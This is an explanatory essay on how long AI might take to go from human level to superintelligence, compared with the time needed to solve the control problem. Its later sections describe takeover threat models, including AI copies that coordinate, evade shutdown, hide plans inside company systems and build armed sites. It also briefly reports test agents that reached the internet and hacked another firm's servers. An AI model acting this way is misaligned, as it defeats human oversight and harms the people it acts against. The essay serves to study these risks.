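# How long from human-level to superhuman AI, and how long until the control problem is solved

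## What is being measured, and why does it matter?

Researchers call the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people to AI that far exceeds them a takeoff. The length of a takeoff is one measure of how fast AI progresses. Much of the worry about takeoffs comes from comparing that length with the time people will need to learn how to keep such systems under control. Nobody knows how long either will take, and serious writers have allowed for takeoffs of anything from minutes to centuries.

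### The basic terms

Human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as people do. For example, a firm could use a single system for bookkeeping, contract law and programming, with results no worse than those of the staff it employs for each. Definitions differ on the exact threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the name many sources use for human-level AI. One requires systems to do most economically valuable work at human level. A much stricter one requires them to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

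Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Chess programs now play so far above the best grandmasters that human advice is of no use to them. A superintelligence would have a lead of that kind in physics, negotiation, military planning and nearly everything else people do with their heads. Chess is also an example of a small-scale takeoff. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, programs took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger than any of them, and the same happened in Go.

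The control problem is how to ensure that AI more capable than people does what they intend, or that people can restrain it if it does not. Suppose a company tells such a system to raise profits, and the system finds that the easiest way is to mislead the auditors, who are not skilled enough to catch it. One remedy, which researchers call alignment, is to give the system goals that rule out fraud. Another is to limit what the system can do, whatever its goals.

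### A date and a gap

A timeline is a forecast of the date of one event, while the length of a takeoff is the time between two events. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* makes much the same distinction between timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards.

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence could be months or decades, as two invented histories illustrate. In both, AI reaches human level in January 2035. In the first, AI systems quickly take over most of the research that produces better AI, and superintelligence arrives that September. In the second, progress is slowed by a shortage of chips and then by experiments that take years to finish, and superintelligence arrives in January 2065. A forecaster who had predicted human-level AI for 2035 would have been exactly right in both, but the forecast would not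 have helped a government judge whether it had eight months or thirty years to prepare for superintelligence. Even if AI doesn't reach human level until 2080, it could be superintelligent by the following spring.

Most published forecasts are timelines. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey only a year before. Even a revision that large leaves the length of the takeoff unknown. To measure it, a survey has to take the arrival of human-level AI as given. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They told respondents to assume that machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years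 or within thirty years of that, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's bands

The idea that machines might pass quickly through the human level is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and improve their abilities. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists this as an argument that the transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover could be rapid.

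I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave a reason to expect AI to pass quickly from human-level to superhuman. Good (1962) imagined a builder who starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point science would develop explosively. If going from an ordinary mind to Newton's adds so little to the cost, AI should reach Newton's level soon after it reaches the ordinary one. This is a guess about costs, which Good made decades before anyone could test it.

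Later writers quote a 1965 passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

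Good's argument starts from a machine already far above every human, so it leaves open how long AI takes to get there from the human level. It also gives no numerical estimate. Elsewhere, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but it was about when such a machine would be built, so its failure is no evidence about how fast things would move afterward. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had seen the runaway clearly but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

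The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the gap as a separate question. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives a timeline that puts superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, then discusses how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared AI progress to a train that probably goes straight through "Humanville Station". He defined takeoff as the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and called it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

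Bostrom also gave a reason for expecting one of the quicker bands. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, sets out the equation behind it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI would supply most of the effort itself, starting at a point he called the crossover. If recalcitrance stays level or falls while effort rises, intelligence grows faster and faster. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

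The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities behave. Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, did not think the argument held. She objected in particular to the claim that rapid progress before the crossover would either be explosive on its own or carry a project to the crossover soon. A project can use its own output to improve itself for a long time before that output accounts for most of its progress. In her example, Google makes its search 10 percent faster. If its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

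Another doubt came up in the discussion under Grace's guide. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet, but an AI would probably have done most of that reading on its way to human level. The development of language models since then supports this objection. They got much of their ability from such text, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that they will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032.

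In the same year Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a short note from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described takeoff speed as the time between near-human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. (They allowed an economic end point as an alternative.) Their ranges differ from Bostrom's. For them a fast takeoff could last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. The same stretch of time can therefore carry different labels:

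| Length of takeoff | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | fast | fast |
| Six months | moderate | fast |
| Five years | moderate | slow |
| Thirty years | slow | slow |

The middle rows cause trouble in practice because current forecasts tend to fall there, so a reader who sees "slow takeoff" needs to know how long a period is meant. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for a closely related stretch, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts. The medians are 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

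### The second clock

The second period to measure is the time until people solve the control problem, though they disagree about what would count as a solution. This period has already begun, because researchers can work on control before human-level AI exists. Bostrom compared the two periods by expressing the hope that people will have the higher mastery needed to survive an intelligence explosion by the time they can set one off.

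Comparing the two timelines matters because the length of the takeoff limits how long people have to observe systems of rising ability, correct their mistakes and adapt their institutions. They need that time to solve the control problem. In a takeoff of days, they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom says of that case that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in the book-notes blog Productivity Readers, 2020).

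Sarma and colleagues include this in their account of the disagreement over takeoff. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage, giving people years to develop safety measures and adapt governance. On the rapid view, the speed-up could happen inside AI laboratories before the products reach the economy, and outsiders might see little of it. A third camp expects superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of shortages of hardware, data or ideas.

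Institutions already have trouble keeping up with AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn, because capabilities had advanced too quickly for its yearly schedule. The entire eight-month history would fit between two annual editions.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons for thinking that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well. First, safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff they would have time to study the actual systems, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread as the issue came to seem imminent, and that might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as all the years before. Third, competitors would have time to catch up, so power would stay more evenly spread and no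 single system's failure would decide the outcome. The multipliers are guesses, but the second reason would matter even if the increase were far smaller. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were also unsure whether having many competing systems is good overall.

They concluded that people should push for slow takeoffs whenever they can, because far more safety work would get done. But they also concluded that technical researchers today should mostly prepare for fast takeoffs, because others would have little time to help and early work would therefore matter most.

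More time also has drawbacks, however. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that during a slow takeoff, AI that was very capable but not yet superhuman would transform the economy and society. So policies and organisations that people set up now might be irrelevant by the time they were needed. And each additional month with dangerous systems is another month in which something can go wrong.

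*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which slowing down has two opposing effects. At full speed, a laboratory puts half its computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of ability. A laboratory that slows down reaches each level knowing more, but it also spends more months there, and the hazards add up each month. These are assumptions of the model, but they show how the time to superhuman AI and the time to solve the control problem can depend on each other.

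### Four dates

Comparing the two timelines requires four dates: when human-level AI arrives, when superintelligence arrives, when AI systems come to hold more power than humanity, and when people solve the control problem. Bostrom illustrates the third with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This shift in power could come later than superintelligence, if a superintelligence spends months inside one company's data centre with little power, or earlier, if people hand their armies and banks to large numbers of human-level systems. The point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover, may come before the shift is visible.

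Here are the two invented histories again, with all four dates filled in:

| Event | Eight-month history | Thirty-year history |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level | January 2035 | January 2035 |
| Superintelligence arrives | September 2035 | January 2065 |
| AI holds more power than humanity | 2036 | 2058 |
| People solve the control problem | 2050 | 2050 |

In both columns, human-level AI arrives on the same day and the control problem is solved in 2050. That is 14 years after AI systems become more powerful than humanity in the eight-month history, and eight years before they do in the thirty-year history. If Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right, 2050 is probably too late a date for the thirty-year history, because far more people would have spent fifteen years working on actual human-level systems.

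## Between which two points do people measure the interval?

Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, but neither point comes with a test for whether AI has reached it. To forecast the interval or measure it afterwards, people need more definite start and end points. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the two terms "very slippery" and says it is hard to say how much more capable than people a superintelligence is without listing what it should be able to do.

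Some forecasters have therefore chosen events based on what AI systems can do, and others on how much human work AI takes over or how the world's output and technology change. The choice matters because the forecast dates for events that sound alike can be decades apart. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

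### What AI systems can do

The most exact start point comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Matthew Barnett's question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) covers the time from "weak AGI" to the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), by a user called casens, keeps the start point but ends at the first superintelligent AI. Forecasters expect this second interval to be about ten months longer.

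Weak AGI is a single software system that passes four tests. An early version of the rules, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required the system to do the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
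- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified, so that developers can't pass by combining four specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what is happening in the game.

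These rules leave little to argue about, since it is clear whether a program has got into the 24th room. If people still disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. A typical college-educated person could easily pass all four tests, but none of them involves doing a job, so a system could pass them and still be unable to keep a company's books. An interval that starts at weak AGI may therefore start well before human-level AI, in which case it includes the time AI needs to get from passing exams to doing jobs.

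Forecasts on Metaculus suggest that this time could be long. In October 2025 the median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027, with superintelligence about 33 months later, in mid-2030. But the site also has a question with stricter tests, about the first "general AI system", and its median was June 2033. Taken together, these forecasts put superintelligence three years before general AI. Different groups answered the questions, and the mid-2030 date comes from adding one median to another, which is not strictly valid. Still, the forecasts are hard to make sense of if weak AGI is taken to be human-level AI.

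The end point, superhuman AI, is harder to test for than the starting point, human-level AI. An exam that people write and mark can show that a system matches people, but nobody has an answer key for questions that no person can answer. Chess avoids this problem because anyone can see who won, but most intellectual work has no such clear result.

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI by jobs instead of exams, as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks AI is already intelligent enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics problems, which demand more intelligence than most office work. It falls short because it gets confused, makes things up, takes too little initiative and has a poor grasp of its own situation. An exam might not reveal these failings, which would matter in almost any job.

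Alexander measures from this start point to two end points. His "superhuman gap" ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. The AI can differ from field to field, so a physics AI smarter than Einstein and a separate music AI smarter than Mozart would both count. His "Bostromian superintelligence gap" ends with an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had independent control of resources such as laboratories and factories. His median is four years for the superhuman gap and ten for the Bostromian one. The forecaster and the start point are the same, so the six-year difference comes entirely from the choice of end point.

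The superhuman gap relies on something close to the ordinary idea of being smarter than people, but its definition depends heavily on the word "obviously". Alexander notes that AI skills are uneven. A system might beat an expert in some contest because it is massively superhuman in a few ways, yet be so inept in others that it forgets what problem it was working on. People could argue for years about whether such a system was smarter than a genius.

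The Bostromian gap avoids that argument because it is defined by a specific feat. But nobody can watch an AI perform the feat without first giving it the laboratories and factories, which may be something people should not do. The feat could also be impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Alexander points out that new technology normally comes from many people tinkering with the technology just before it. If each step has to spread through society before the next one is possible, and spreading takes more than a year, no AI can fit a hundred steps into one year. He also notes that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the whole century from 4100 to 4000 BC, which is a reason to doubt that this limit is fixed.

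Setting a low bar for the start point makes any of these intervals longer. Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Someone who says "AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2035" may expect an eight-year takeoff, or may expect a useful office assistant in 2027, AI that matches human professionals in 2034, and superintelligence a year later.

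### What AI could automate and what it has automated

In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures the interval from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100 percent. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. Even plumbing includes some, such as making sense of what is under the sink. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so tasks that employers spent more on count for more.

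In his definition, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. Firms' delays in adopting AI therefore don't lower the number. AI can "automate" a task, rather than just perform it, only if there is also enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does that task. If a new model translates as well as any professional, but the world has only enough chips to run a tenth of the copies needed, AI can perform translation but can't yet automate it.

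Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary. A start point of 5 percent would be too low, because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes such as driving. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the world. He estimates that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that pays for human labour, so a fifth of the labour is worth about $10 trillion.

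His interval ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's begins. AI that could do every cognitive task as well as a human professional is human-level AI on a strict definition, and Davidson covers the approach to it because he thinks that is where the more important disagreement lies. His model gives a median of about three years for this stretch. Someone who read that as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence would be quoting a figure for a different period. (For that later period, Davidson's best guess is less than a year.)

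The measure tracks ability directly and fits into economic models of automation. But no statistical office publishes the share of tasks that AI could automate, and Davidson admits that it would be hard to measure in practice. The set of tasks also changes as people invent new kinds of work, and AI will add more. A count based on the 2020 economy would therefore match the actual economy less and less over time.

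Another way to measure the interval is by the share of work that machines have taken over. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes the time between automating 15 percent of labour and automating 60 percent. The share automated by a later year is the percentage fall in the human hours needed to produce what people's work in 2023 was meant to produce, or close substitutes. By this method, perhaps 95 percent of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, because office workers now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. Ordering screens at McDonald's count as a substitute for waiters, even though a waiter might be more attentive.

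The base year has to be recent. Most people once worked in farming and now don't, so measured against a time when they did, more than 99 percent of labour is already gone.

Researchers could in principle check this measure, because it counts hours of work that people no longer do. That would take effort, though, and the list marks the question as possibly too difficult to settle. The count also includes automation other than AI, such as the ordering screens. And it covers physical labour, which Davidson's measure leaves out except for the thinking involved. If AI could do every desk job but good robots took another fifteen years, Davidson's interval would be almost over while this one was still far from its end. The list also has a variant that runs from the point where 10 percent of labour could be automated to the point where 60 percent could be. This removes the delay in adoption, but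 the list calls it "less resolvable", since nobody can count hours that AI could have saved but didn't.

Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It includes releasing the system, its spread through society, regulatory hurdles and adapting it to particular jobs. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Judging by AI companies' revenue, AI has spread faster so far, so he halves that figure to get a median estimate of ten years.

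The comparison with computers might overstate the delay. A company that bought computers also had to hire an IT department and security experts, whereas an AGI could do that work itself. Regulation could lengthen the delay, but Alexander notes that it has delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years. He expects AI to start in jobs that don't require government approval.

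His median of ten years for diffusion is much longer than his four years for the superhuman gap. If both are about right, AI will be smarter than the best human experts while most offices are still learning to use human-level AI. Employment figures would then be a poor measure of how far a takeoff had gone.

### What happens to output and technology

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses only the size of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins, because output will at least double over any four years that include a one-year doubling, unless a slump cancels the gain.

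An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years it has to grow by about 19 percent a year, and to double in one it has to grow by 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff, on this test, would involve growth far faster than the world economy has ever had. Unlike in a fast takeoff, people would live through several years of it before growth became faster still. Christiano thought a slow takeoff likely because before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably have built a slightly weaker one and put it to work.

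The test needs no definition of intelligence, and economists already collect the data, but its result is a yes or a no rather than a length of time. Davidson considered measuring the years between economic growth of 5 percent a year and growth of 30 percent. Besides Barnett's question about oracles, Metaculus lists one about the time from AGI to the first year in which world output is 25 percent higher than in every previous year. Comparing output with every previous year excludes a rebound from a depression. The question also allows for a negative interval, in case the jump in output comes before AGI.

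Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objects that output may lag behind the events that matter. The point of no return could come while the economic statistics still look ordinary. A laboratory might build a superintelligence and keep it for its own research, and the system could be dangerous long before it had replaced many accountants. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, likewise argues that economic impact will probably trail the most advanced capabilities, which may pose the most risk. Davidson also gave this as the drawback of using growth rates, since capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks limited their effect on output.

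Whether Kokotajlo is right depends largely on the diffusion gap. If firms put each new system to work within months, output will rise along with capability, as Christiano expected. If Alexander's medians are closer to the truth, output will lag capability by years. The objection is strongest against using output as a warning. Historians could still use it to measure how quickly AI had changed the world, because they could wait for the figures.

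The Samotsvety post mentions another of Barnett's questions, about the first year in which the world uses more than 130 percent of the energy it used in any earlier year. Energy is easier to compare across decades than money, because a joule doesn't change with prices. But energy use could also lag behind capability, since someone has to build the power stations first.

In 2026 Cotra proposed a measure that lies somewhere between capability and output. It is the number of years of progress that fields of physical technology, such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, will make in each calendar year after AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. A year of progress means the average yearly improvement that human scientists and engineers have made in these fields over roughly the last 20 years.

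Cotra uses the measure to separate views that otherwise sound alike. All of them can accept the same date for the automation of science, and she uses 2028 as an example:

- On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes while this is going on, and then it advances by centuries in months, weeks or days.
- On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own development that much until machines also do the physical work, such as making chips. Technology accelerates more gradually, and outsiders see it happening earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
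- Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to keep up a pace that would otherwise have slackened. For them there is no takeoff at all.

These differences matter for safety. If a six-month lead in AI brought weapons centuries ahead, the leader could probably impose its will on everyone else, but it probably couldn't if the weapons were only one year ahead.

Cotra's measure is a rate, so it needs a threshold before it can give an interval. Alexander's Bostromian end point, a century of technology in one year, would be one, equal to 100 on her scale. But Alexander's definition concerns what an AI could achieve if it had the laboratories and factories, while Cotra counts progress that has actually happened. Her measure therefore lags behind what AI is capable of. On the fast view, it would stay low throughout the months in which AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman,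 and rise sharply only afterwards. Cotra accepts this because she wants to show how a takeoff will feel to people outside the AI companies. She doesn't explain how to add up progress in different fields, which would be difficult because there is no agreed way to compare, for example, a better battery with a better rocket.

### One invented history

Here is an invented history that contains the events from all these measures. Each has happened by January of the year given.

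| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2028 | One system passes the four tests for weak AGI |
| 2030 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 2032 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| 2033 | Machines have taken over 15% of the labour of 2023 |
| 2034 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, including those of scientists |
| 2035 | AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields |
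| 2036 | The first superintelligent oracle exists |
| 2038 | The first superintelligent AI exists, and could produce a century of technology in a year if it had the laboratories and factories |
| 2040 | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs |
| 2042 | World output has doubled in four years |
| 2044 | Technology advances by 100 years, at the old pace, per calendar year |
| 2045 | Machines have taken over 60% of the labour of 2023 |
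| 2046 | World output has doubled in one year |

In this timeline, Alexander's superhuman gap lasts three years, from January 2032 to January 2035. Davidson's interval lasts four years, from 2030 to 2034. The time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI is ten years, partly because AI passed the four tests four years before it could do most office jobs. The labour measure gives twelve years, from 2033 to 2045, seven of them after superintelligence. If four people each reported a different one of these figures, they would seem to disagree about how fast the takeoff was, even though they agreed on every date.

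This takeoff was slow by Christiano's test, because output doubled over the four years from January 2038 to January 2042, well before it doubled within a single year. But superintelligence already existed when those four years began. A government that waited for output to surge before preparing would have started too late, which is Kokotajlo's worry.

The most useful intervals for work on the control problem start at human-level AI and end at some form of superintelligence. In this history they last three to six years, depending on the end point, whereas someone who planned by the labour measure would have expected twelve years.

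| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Main weakness | Length in the invented history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI to superintelligent AI | one system passes four set tests | the first superintelligent AI exists | may start well below human level | 10 years |
| Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | one system passes four set tests | an AI that only answers questions is superintelligent | same start; ignores the ability to act | 8 years |
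| Superhuman gap | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI is obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | people may dispute what is obvious | 3 years |
| Bostromian superintelligence gap | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI could advance technology by a century in a year | nobody can check without handing over laboratories and factories | 6 years |
| Cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 20% | AI could readily automate 100% | ends at about human level; hard to measure | 4 years |
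| Labour | machines have taken over 15% of 2023's labour | machines have taken over 60% | depends on adoption and robots | 12 years |
| Diffusion gap | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI does half of them | measures adoption, not ability | 8 years |
| Christiano's test | output doubles in four years | output doubles in one year | gives no length; output may lag | slow |
| Physical technology | AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work | progress reaches a chosen pace, here 100 years per year | no agreed way to add up progress; lags behind software | 10 years |

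## How could one tell that AI systems hold more power than humanity?

The measures so far track what AI systems can do, how much work they have taken over and how fast the economy grows. They don't show who would prevail if people and AI systems wanted different things. The point at which AI systems would prevail may be the most important end point for the control problem, because while people still hold power they can correct a mistake, even about an AI far cleverer than they are. It is also harder to date than superintelligence. In the two invented histories that began in January 2035, AI came to hold more power than humanity in 2036 and in 2058, but a historian in either world would have to define "more power than humanity" before choosing a year.

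### Three meanings of "more power"

AI systems could be more powerful than humanity in three senses:

- They command more resources than people do, such as computing power, labour, money and weapons.
- They would win a conflict with all people combined.
- People can no longer reverse the decisions that AI systems make.

AI systems could surpass humanity in different kinds of power years apart. Suppose that by 2038 they do most of the world's work and decide how to invest most of its money. They command more resources than people do, but a company can still replace its AI with human staff within days. By 2043, a country that took AI out of its banks and ministries would fall behind its rivals within a year, so no party that proposes it can win an election, and people can no longer reverse what the systems decide. People could still win a war against AI if they all fought on the same side,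 because they run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. They lose that advantage in 2051, when robots take over those jobs too.

People could win a war against AI systems in 2043 and yet be unable to change a bank's lending policy, because winning would require all people to act together, which they have never done. AI systems don't need to be able to defeat all of humanity if it never unites.

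The order could also be different. While it owns nothing and nobody acts on its decisions, a superintelligence confined to a laboratory might be able to design both a virus that kills nearly everyone and robots to keep its servers running afterwards.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a related three-way distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Someone watching only for domination could miss the other two, because neither requires an AI to give anyone orders.

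### Whose power is it?

Money or computing power that an AI controls can still add to human power. Suppose an AI manages $500 billion for a pension fund. If it invests as the trustees wish and they can replace it, the trustees have become more powerful. If it has goals of its own and can keep the trustees from noticing, the money adds to the AI's power instead. So comparing power by counting resources requires knowing what each system would do in a conflict. Knowing that AI managed 90 percent of the world's wealth wouldn't be enough to tell whether people were more powerful than ever or had already lost power to AI.

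Ownership records can also mislead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems might use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent servers and buy land for them. The resulting "AI headquarters" would officially be human property, so a measure of power based on ownership records would credit it to humans.

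Even when an AI serves its owner faithfully, the owner may gain power over everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has complete control and its rivals are at its mercy. Humans would still hold the power, but most of humanity would have lost it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a state racing for such a position may never get it, because advanced AI will probably have goals of its own. The advantage the state had built up would then belong to the AI.

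### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to win such a conflict a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI, a company or a state, and could have the advantage without using it.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the threshold depends on the holder's situation. A technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI that could kill everyone but would stop working a week later, when the power stations failed, could end human history without having a decisive strategic advantage.

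Historical cases show how hard the advantage is to recognise. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples, since a few hundred men twice overthrew an empire of millions. Others replied that disease had contributed heavily to the Spanish victories and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy.

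The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. Another reader doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans. People still disagree about 1945 decades later, so they are unlikely to agree on how powerful an AI is if it has not yet attacked anyone.

Wealth is also a poor guide to who holds power. In the same discussion, Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If AI made it 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking everyone else's. He allowed an exception for a sudden change in which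 resources matter. If research by AI became most of what was worth having, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer might not gain such an advantage. However, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that an AI able to overwhelm rivals equipped with today's systems might not overwhelm rivals only slightly behind it. These arguments all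 concern weapons and defences that don't exist, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He asks the reader to assume that AI systems with roughly human abilities are, for whatever reason, working together to overthrow people. Then he works out how many there would be.

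His figures are based on a report by Cotra. Training the first human-level system, around 2036, takes about 10^30 computer operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. Its developer could therefore use the computing power that trained it to run copies for a total of:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one, and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each computer, so their numbers could reach billions.

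The result depends heavily on how much computing power the system needs to run compared with training it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the developer would start with 3 million copies, about the population of a large city. Growth from there might still be fast, but people would have longer to react.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers, but thinks a large population of them would find a way round this. They could break into a company's computers and appear to be working for the company while making plans or moving money elsewhere. Once they had their own site, they could arm it well enough that governments would hesitate to attack, as governments do now with many small countries.

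Another objection is that many companies and states will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the systems side with each other against all their owners. Much of his case therefore depends on his assumption that the systems would coordinate. There is some evidence that AI systems can coordinate without permission. In a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. But that took far less coordination than hundreds of millions of copies would need to hide a common plan from everyone who uses them.

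If Karnofsky is right, the time from human-level AI to AI that would win a war could be short even if superintelligence is decades away. In the thirty-year history, for example, superintelligence arrives in 2065, but the danger could begin within a few years of 2035.

### The point of no return

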